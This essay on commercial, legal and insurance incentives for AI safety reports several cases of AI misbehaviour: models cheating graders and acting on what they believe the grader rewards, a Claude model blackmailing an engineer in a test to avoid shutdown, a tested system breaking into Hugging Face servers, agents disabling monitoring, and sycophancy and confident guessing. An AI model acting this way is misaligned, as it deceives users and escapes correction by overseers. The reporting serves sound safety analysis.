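If a company reports that its new model is safer, its safety work may not be the reason. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 12 ability tests into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety tests matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

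| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
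| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench therefore tracked capability at least as closely as a typical ability test. A company could build a larger model, do no extra safety work, and report progress on all three, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

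If a more capable model repeats fewer false medical claims, its users are safer. But the company would have built that model anyway to attract customers, so we can't tell from its higher safety score how much the company's safety spending helped. To find out, we would have to compare models of similar ability.

Ren and colleagues also report an argument that much of what companies call alignment is "business alignment". Developers train models on people's preferences about tasks such as writing code, summarising and editing, and people generally prefer the more competent answer. A customer who pays extra for a well-aligned model may therefore be paying mostly for a more capable one. The market will supply plenty of that kind of safety, but we can't infer from this whether it will also supply the kinds that don't rise with capability.

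The models in that study are now old, and none of the tests in the table covers agents that use tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on agent tasks. Models with more knowledge were better at retail customer service (correlation +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). When the second comparison was expanded to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16, with a wide margin of error. It is unclear whether more capable models behave worse in these scenarios, but there is little sign that they behave better.

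Some tests for agents can instead make a weak model look safe. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, counts a failed attempt as safe. Of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on this test, and it had the second-lowest score on a hard science test. In another test, R-Judge, models classify records of an agent's behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

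Models of similar ability also differed in safety depending on which developer made them. The study can't establish the cause, but this suggests that developers' choices matter. Customers could reward the developers of safer models, but they would first need a test that identifies them, and the tests ranked the same models quite differently.

### Failures that customers notice and failures they don't

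Developers train reasoning models partly by having an automatic grader score their work. A coding model may learn to cheat, for instance by writing a program that passes the grader's tests without doing what the user asked. Customers notice when the program doesn't work, and they may switch to a competitor. So a company has a good commercial reason to fix this kind of cheating, even if it has no interest in safety.

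Customers are much less likely to notice a model that behaves well only because it expects a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. The two may behave differently when nobody is checking or when the grader makes a mistake. Until then, customers get the same product from both and have no reason to pay more for the well-intentioned one.

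Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first set, the grader rewards finishing the task above all, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model tends to do what it has learned its grader rewards, the copy trained on the first set should break the promise more often.

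They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. With an early version, the copy that believed the grader wanted the task finished broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other copy broke it 24% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so further training had made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. OpenAI did not release these versions. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others.

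This is hard to correct with more training of the same kind. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, so the training doesn't penalise it. It may also do well on a company's safety tests. Customers can't make the measurement themselves unless the provider lets them retrain the model, and they would have little reason to pay for it even if they could.

Preventing the cheating that customers notice might still reduce a problem they don't notice, which is that the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, those beliefs had an average effect of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. If learning to cheat increases this dependence, a company that prevents cheating to please its customers may also get a model with better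 motives. But if the company only penalises the cheating it catches, the model may instead learn what the grader can detect.

The training method seems to matter a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to fix misbehaviour in older Claude models, such as blackmailing an engineer in a fictional test scenario to avoid being shut down. Training on very similar scenarios improved the models' scores on the test but not their behaviour in separate audits. Training a model to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas generalised much better and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems, and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, also helped.

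Kutasov and colleagues could tell that the narrow training hadn't produced a real improvement because they also ran audits that didn't resemble the training. A customer who saw only the test scores could have concluded that it had.

A developer could repeat the o3 measurement before and after fixing a cheating problem to learn how much the fix also protects against failures that customers can't see. If the model becomes less sensitive to its grader, then responding to complaints about bad code also provides some of that protection. If the cheating stops but the sensitivity remains, the developer will need another reason to pay for it.

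## How much safety will business customers, courts and insurers pay for?

Deployers, like the travel agencies in the earlier example, bear the cost of many failures in the models they buy, so they have a reason to pay for safer ones. Tsoy works out how much they would spend and how much of the money would reach the provider.

In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each competing deployer then negotiates an access fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally decides how much to sell. Everyone anticipates the later steps, so we can solve the model backwards, starting with the deployers' decisions.

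### What a deployer spends

Accidents add to the cost of everything a deployer sells:

accident cost per unit sold = b / (n_eff)^β

Here n_eff is the effective number of safety training examples behind the deployer's product, and b is the accident cost per unit when n_eff is 1. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as n_eff grows. When β is 1, doubling n_eff halves the accident cost per unit.

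The examples come from both companies:

n_eff = k + n^ρ

The deployer buys k examples and the provider trains on n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples help a particular business less than examples from its own work. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples help a travel agency as much as 100 of its own.

Each example costs the deployer λ. The symbol A stands for how much profit the deployer loses per dollar of extra cost on each unit, which depends on how much it sells and how strong its competitors are. Accidents therefore cost the deployer bA / (n_eff)^β in total. It keeps buying examples until the next one would save less than λ, which gives

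k* = max(0, (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) − n^ρ)

The term (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)) is the total amount of safety training the deployer wants. The deployer buys whatever part of this the provider has not already supplied, or nothing if the provider has supplied enough.

Suppose β is 1, bA is $1,000,000 and an example costs $1, leaving aside the provider's share. The deployer buys 1,000 examples, the square root of a million. It spends $1,000 on data and loses another $1,000 to accidents. If it bears only a quarter of the harm, it acts as if bA were $250,000 and buys 500 examples. Its own costs fall to $1,000, but the total cost to society rises from $2,000 to $2,500.

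| Share of the harm the deployer bears | Examples it buys | Cost of data | Harm from accidents | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 25% | 500 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 4% | 200 | $200 | $5,000 | $5,200 |
| 1% | 100 | $100 | $10,000 | $10,100 |

A deployer that bears only 4% of the harm still buys a fifth of the ideal number of training examples, because the first few prevent so many accidents. So we should expect even fairly careless companies to pay for basic safety training. They leave out the later training, which prevents fewer accidents per dollar but would still benefit society by more than it costs.

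### What the provider earns from a safer model

If the provider's training is worth 300 examples to our deployer, the deployer buys the other 700 and the total remains 1,000. The provider's work saves the deployer $300 without making the product any safer. In Tsoy's formula, the product becomes safer only once the provider supplies more than the deployer would have bought on its own.

The provider shares in that saving through the access fee. Suppose 100 deployers use its model, ρ is 0.5, each example costs $1, whoever buys it, and the provider can bargain for half of what the deployers save. If it trains on 625 examples, each deployer can buy 25 fewer, and together they save $2,500. The provider collects $1,250 and makes its maximum profit of $625. If it trained on 2,500 examples, the deployers would save $5,000. The industry would be $2,500 better off, compared with $1,875 when the provider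 trains on 625 examples, but the provider would spend its entire $2,500 share on data and make no profit.

The deployers would pay the provider for the extra work if they could negotiate together. But each negotiates its own fee, so the provider may invest too little. In this example, that wastes money but doesn't affect safety, because the deployers make up the difference. It is more worrying when a deployer uses the model as it comes, with no safety training of its own, because the product is then only as safe as the provider makes it. This is probably common among small businesses.

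In Tsoy's model, the type of fee also affects how much a provider invests in safety. Charging by the token raises the deployer's cost for each sale, which makes the deployer less competitive. Each dollar of fees then costs the deployer more than a dollar, so it agrees to pay less. A flat subscription avoids this, so the provider invests more in safety.

Competing deployers tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits that company but not the industry. With five deployers, β equal to 1 and products that are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that each wants about 1.9 times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profit. This is about 9% more than would be best for the companies and their buyers together, but that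 comparison leaves out any uncompensated harm to buyers.

However, total safety training can fall as the first few competing deployers arrive. Each new competitor reduces the sales over which a deployer can spread the cost of this training, so each deployer does less. The total rises again once there are so many deployers that the provider, whose work benefits them all, does more than any of them would do alone.

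Tsoy suggests that rival providers or free open-weight models would lower the access fee without changing how much anyone invests in safety. But this extension matches each deployer with a provider before the provider chooses its level of safety. In a real market, a provider might invest more in safety to win deployers.

### Damages, standards and subsidies

The table applies Tsoy's formula to the deployer that bears a quarter of the harm. Each of the three policies leads the deployer to buy 1,000 examples instead of 500.

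| Policy | Deployer pays | Taxpayers pay | Harm left to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $0 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| Damages for the rest of the harm | $2,000 | $0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Minimum standard of 1,000 examples | $1,250 | $0 | $750 | $2,000 |
| Subsidy for 75% of the cost of data | $500 | $750 | $750 | $2,000 |

A fine would affect the deployer in the same way as damages, but the money would go to the government instead of the victims. Tsoy warns that fines and strict standards reduce profits and could slow AI adoption. Sometimes slower adoption is the right result. If using AI is worth $1,500 to this deployer before it pays for data and accidents, damages of this size would make it stop, as it should, because the total cost to society is $2,000. Under the minimum standard or the subsidy, it would keep using AI.

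Fines can also be too high. A deployer that had to pay four times the harm would buy 2,000 examples, and the total cost would be $2,500, the same as when it paid for only a quarter of the harm.

Another option is to audit the provider and require a minimum amount of safety training. If deployers already do some safety training of their own, a moderate requirement saves the industry money but leaves the final product as safe as before. The requirement improves safety only when the provider has to do more than the deployers would have chosen. Subsidising the provider has the same limitation. Tsoy finds no case in which a minimum standard reduces safety, whereas in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a weak standard can reduce it.

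In Tsoy's model, how the law divides a given liability between the provider and the deployer affects only the access fee, because the provider charges more to cover its share. Adding new liability usually increases safety spending, but not if most of it is for accidents that training could not prevent. Liability of that kind mainly makes the business less profitable, which gives it less reason to invest.

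More safety training isn't necessarily justified, even when all the harm to consumers is counted. Fewer accidents make the product cheaper, so people use more of it. If some accidents are unavoidable, more use will lead to more of them.

### What the model leaves out

Tsoy's results come from equations, not from data on what companies spend. Tsoy assumes that deployers are identical, that fines and audits work perfectly, and that everyone knows how often accidents happen. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes a model less useful, but safety training made several reasoning models much worse at maths and science.

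Most importantly, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers errors such as toxic language or unqualified advice, which are frequent enough that a company can see them become rarer with training. A company cannot estimate in the same way the value of another thousand training examples meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened. The model also assumes that a company always pays its share of the cost, but a disaster could cost more than the company is worth.

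### When the victim is not a customer

In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face had not bought the system, so it could not respond by paying less for it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout, distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt other people. Trout argues that the market handles harm to customers fairly well, because customers reward a company for fixing the failures they notice. A company has much less to gain from protecting other people, so the law has to supply most of the incentive.

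A company that has to compensate its victims counts their losses as its own. But what influences its decisions is the amount it expects to pay:

expected liability = harm × chance that the company has to pay for it

If half the victims never learn what caused their losses, or can't afford to sue, the company can expect to pay for only half the harm. In Tsoy's example, it would then buy about 700 examples instead of 1,000.

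California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and deceived the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the company a "public nuisance" because its conduct could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

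Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and to give up any profits from the risky ones. These remedies work differently from damages. Suppose a company saves $10 million by leaving out a safeguard, which exposes other people to $50 million of expected harm, and half of such cases succeed in court. Damages would cost the company $25 million on average, so it would install the safeguard. If it only had to return the $10 million it saved, it would lose $5 million on average and still gain $5 million overall by leaving the safeguard out. The threat would be much stronger if the court also took everything the company had earned from the model.

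An order to change practices could matter more than damages, which depend on harm that has already happened and on a company that can still pay for it. If the court accepts that a serious enough risk is itself a nuisance, it could require safeguards before a disaster. But a judge would then have to decide which safeguards an AI developer needs, and developers themselves disagree about this. The case shows what a state is willing to attempt, but it was only weeks old in early December, so we don't yet know what a court will allow.

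The suit also shows how liability can discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, along with its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects its safety research to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to publish less of it, or to avoid looking for problems. Courts could reduce this effect by counting voluntary disclosure in a company's favour. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so saying little carries some legal risk too.

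States are also suing on behalf of customers. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's announcement *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that several attorneys general had begun pressing the company about the Hugging Face incident by August.

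### When the loss is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company worth $2 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year. The company would spend $5 million a year to save itself $1 million, so it would not buy the safeguard.

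Bankruptcy also has a small effect in the other direction. If an accident bankrupts the company, its creditors and victims get all its money, including the $5 million it saved by skipping the safeguard. So in years when the accident happens, the safeguard costs the owners nothing. This could make a company more careful if accidents were common, but at odds of 1 in 1,000 it reduces the real cost of the safeguard by only 0.1%.

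To see whether AI developers are judgment-proof, Trout asks whether they could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each has net assets worth hundreds of billions. Many start-ups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to classify, because they might be able to raise the money from investors, but those investors might also panic and try to get out. Trout's figures are from mid-2025, and both companies have raised a lot of money since then, so a $20 billion bill is probably a less serious threat to them now. But a disaster can cost far more than that.

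Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness (being unable to pay the full damages for an accident) is a lesser problem for the largest developers. Trout thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because other pressures matter more, including competition and founders' tendency to be overconfident. This is an intuition rather than a measurement. If it is right, making developers richer or better insured will not be enough to make them careful, and much will depend on what insurers demand in return for cover.

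### How insurance could make companies safer

Insurance can solve the problem of the $2 billion company if the insurer prices the risk correctly. Full cover would cost $20 million a year without the safeguard and $10 million with it, ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit. The company would therefore spend $5 million on the safeguard to save $10 million in premiums. But it would not buy this cover unless the law required it, because it would be paying $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million. Trout cites evidence from environmental accidents that companies with too few assets do take less care and that compulsory insurance can help.

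If the insurer can't tell whether the company has the safeguard, it will charge the same premium either way. The company then loses the $1 million incentive it had before and has no reason to install the safeguard. Economists call this moral hazard. In Tsoy's example, a deployer with full cover at a fixed price would buy no safety examples. If the policy left it to pay 20% of each loss, it would buy about 450, less than half as many as it would buy without insurance.

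Insurers have to inspect their customers, set conditions, charge careless companies more, or refuse to cover them. Some also do safety research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well vehicles protect people in crashes. Millions of drivers would have found it hard to organise that testing themselves. An insurer covering AI could also certify products. A hospital that can't judge a supplier's safety claims might reasonably trust an insurer that will lose money if those claims are false.

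Trout also expects insurers to take rare disasters more seriously than the companies they insure do. Managers often change jobs within a few years and may never see the accident they failed to prevent, but their company pays for the risk every year through its premium. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. But an underwriter who earns a bonus for selling policies may also have left before the claims arrive.

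Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance succeeds but did not fund the research. Insurers have made some industries safer, but in others they underpriced risks to win business or helped customers avoid liability by hiding information.

### What insurers are willing to cover

EconoFact notes that ordinary liability and cyber policies already cover many AI risks. Trout reports that insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false information and copyright violations. But according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims.

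Some insurers are now removing cover for AI risks. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August 2026, and found no replacement cover among the products of state-licensed insurers. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) describes exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

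An exclusion can make a deployer more careful, because the deployer has to pay for its own accidents. That works only if the deployer knows about the exclusion, and Lucas reports that most businesses haven't checked. The exclusion also means that nobody inspects the deployer's safeguards, and that victims may get nothing if the deployer can't pay. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that businesses without cover may also put off using AI.

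According to EconoFact, insurers are reluctant to cover AI because they have little reliable data on AI accidents and fear that the losses could be enormous. Data on ordinary accidents should improve with time. Semafor compares AI with cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers had no history to guide them and lost a lot of money. They raised prices, narrowed their cover and built better models of the risk, and the market survived. But those insurers learned from frequent cyberattacks, and AI catastrophes will be too rare for insurers to learn from in the same way.

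The largest developers already need more cover than they can get. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had secured perhaps $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though sources disputed the figure. That is 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion. A year later, Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) adds that there may be no single insurer with the capacity to cover such an incident.

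Companies list every danger they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. But it is consistent with Trout's account of existing policies, which almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single error, however many people it hurts. Insurers therefore have the least reason to scrutinise the accidents for which developers most need their scrutiny.

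### Would compulsory insurance work?

Trout proposes that the law require large AI developers to insure against catastrophes that hurt people other than their customers, and leave insurance for ordinary accidents to the market. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) similarly proposes a mutual that would enforce standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research.

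A single insurer has some advantages over several competing ones. Developers couldn't shop around for the weakest standards. The insurer would also have more reason than any one developer to pay for safety research that all of them could use. Each member developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want them to be careful. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns, because the developer would then set its own premium and inspect its own safeguards.

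But a mutual insurer with a handful of members can't spread risk widely. If five developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion, perhaps just as the accident was driving customers and investors away from all of them. The members would also be competitors, who might be reluctant to show one another their safeguards, or might agree on standards that suit themselves. An outside regulator would probably have to approve the standards and check the inspections.

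The insurer would still have to price accidents that have never happened. Even a rough premium could improve safety if it reliably fell when a developer adopted a good safeguard. The insurer would need to know which safeguards reduce the risk and by how much. If it guessed badly, developers would spend money on measures that lowered the premium but not the risk.

Compulsory insurance also can't cover losses beyond what insurers can pay. When the United States required nuclear operators to buy insurance, both they and the insurers made clear that the government would have to back the policies. For AI disasters too large for any insurer, Trout has suggested that the government charge developers a premium and spend the money on safety. The premium would work as a tax on risk. A developer that knew the government would pay for the worst disasters would have less reason to prevent them, unless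 making its systems safer lowered its premium. No premium could compensate anyone for human extinction, so in that case the payments would help only by encouraging precautions.

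## When do users reward less safe behaviour?

Customers push companies towards safety only if they prefer the safer product. With chatbots, they sometimes prefer the riskier one because it flatters them, sounds confident or keeps them company. A company that removes the risky behaviour may lose users to competitors that keep it, so more competition can make the products less safe.

### Flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. In April 2025, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had started to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward in training. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this extra reward and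 some other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. As well as flattering users, the new version fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It has since promised to block a release over problems like this even when user tests look good.

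Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. One version of the chatbot endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality and themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

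In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They read either a flattering reply that took their side or a critical one that didn't, then wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read the flattering one. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

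Ordinary chatbots flatter people too. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

In these experiments, the alternative to flattery was a chatbot that disapproved of the user, so they don't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging version, without telling them which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one. These people were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that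 it gave the most useful advice.

The neutral version may have been a weak competitor. Ordinary models validate people so readily that the researchers needed a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's answers, which could have made them sound cold. A company could offer a chatbot that is warm but also willing to disagree, and the experiment didn't measure how many people would choose that.

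Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. Those assigned to the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions at the end than those assigned to the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the average effect in everyday use is probably smaller. But users who become a little less satisfied with their friends are unlikely to blame a chatbot that feels helpful.

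### How much flattery do people want?

People do not always prefer more flattery, so competition may not keep increasing it. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. For some decisions they could consult an ordinary chatbot, and for others one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no significant rise in sycophancy since 2024.

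The ordinary chatbot even improved people's decisions. It gave 63% more arguments for what a person was already inclined to do than against it, but the arguments against seem to have been informative enough to affect decisions. People who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together, and they made smaller errors on questions that had a right answer. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Extra flattery reduced the benefit but did not make the chatbot harmful.

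The type of decision probably explains much of the difference from the studies of personal conflicts. Someone choosing an investment wants to make a good choice, while someone who has hurt a friend may mainly want to hear that it wasn't their fault. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more damage where a person's identity or self-esteem is involved.

Both sets of results make sense if companies supply roughly the amount of flattery that users like best. Suppose that, on a scale of flattery from 0 to 10, users like 6 best and their judgement begins to suffer at 3. A company at 9 would gain users by flattering them less, and one at 3 by flattering them more, so competition would move both to 6. This would prevent extreme flattery, like that of the GPT-4o update, but preserve milder flattery that still does some harm.

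### Guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models keep making up answers they don't know partly because the most influential tests reward it. These tests usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore only raise a model's score, so a model trained to do well on such tests learns to guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

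They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, then

expected score from answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1 point, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a threshold of 0.75, Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.

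OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. The table adds the scores they would have received with penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

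Under the usual scoring, o4-mini finishes two points ahead of the other model despite making almost three times as many mistakes. It would finish behind if each mistake lost it even 5% of the points for a right answer, because it gives only two more right answers but 49 more wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty because both models would probably then guess less.

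For every 100 questions on this test, o4-mini answered 75 wrongly and declined to answer one, so it guessed in 99% of the cases where it didn't give the right answer. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini was 33%. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reports the same kind of rate for newer models on its own test. In autumn 2026, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so a leading developer can build a capable model that rarely guesses.

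A low guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes, because it doesn't measure how much the model knows. A model that fails on 5 questions in 100 and guesses on 59% of those makes about 3 mistakes. One that fails on 80 and guesses on only 4% of those also makes about 3, but it answers 20 questions correctly instead of 95. A buyer needs to know both the guessing rate and the share of questions the model answers correctly.

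### Do buyers punish guessing?

Buyers can't punish guessing unless they notice it, and a model's tone is a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, and answers that didn't were wrong 40% of the time. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A company that relies on these ratings may therefore teach its models to sound surer than they should.

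Businesses can find out how often a model is wrong more easily than consumers can. A travel agency can give a model 1,000 old customer questions whose answers it already knows, count the mistakes, and estimate what each would have cost in refunds. If a mistake costs the agency ten times what a right answer earns, it should strongly prefer the more cautious of the two OpenAI models. A consumer usually asks a question because they don't know the answer, and may never check it. Some buyers, such as Elicit's customers, do pay for accuracy.

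But businesses don't always have a reason to care about wrong answers. A publisher that pays for articles by the page view may lose little when an article contains a false date, and an employee who asks a chatbot for a quick summary may not check it any more carefully than a consumer would. Sales data could help test whether businesses punish guessing more than consumers do. If they do, then among models similar in ability and price, those that guess less should have a larger share of business sales than of consumer sales.

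### Companions and time spent

Companion chatbots, such as those from Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend or partner. If the company sells advertising, longer conversations earn it more money directly. If it charges a flat subscription, longer conversations increase its computing costs, but a user who becomes attached may stay subscribed for longer.

Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 5 cents. A user who talks for 10 hours a month and has an 80% chance of renewing each month will stay for five months on average, and the company will make $47.50. A user who talks for 40 hours and has a 90% chance of renewing will stay for ten months, and the company will make $80. The company therefore has a financial reason to encourage attachment, whether or not attachment benefits the user.

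In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested how this attachment develops. They made five versions of an open model, from cold and formal to extremely friendly, and had 2,028 British adults each talk to one of them every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

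People's attachment didn't fade in the same way. Those with a friendly version felt sadder when the conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. But they didn't find it more helpful, and their emotional and social health was no better. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one.

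As with flattery, more friendliness was not always better. People liked a moderate level best, and that level also produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that friendliness rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was still somewhat less friendly than the version people liked best. If the trend continued, companies would be moving their models towards the level that creates the most attachment.

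These results also help explain how OpenAI's user test could have misled it in April 2025. A short test measures how much people enjoy a new personality at first, and some of that enjoyment wears off. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if OpenAI asks people whether they are still satisfied, but much less if it only counts how often they come back, because people can keep returning to something they enjoy less and less.

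Using an AI companion may increase demand for it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. They chose immediately afterwards, so the experiments didn't measure how long the effect lasted.

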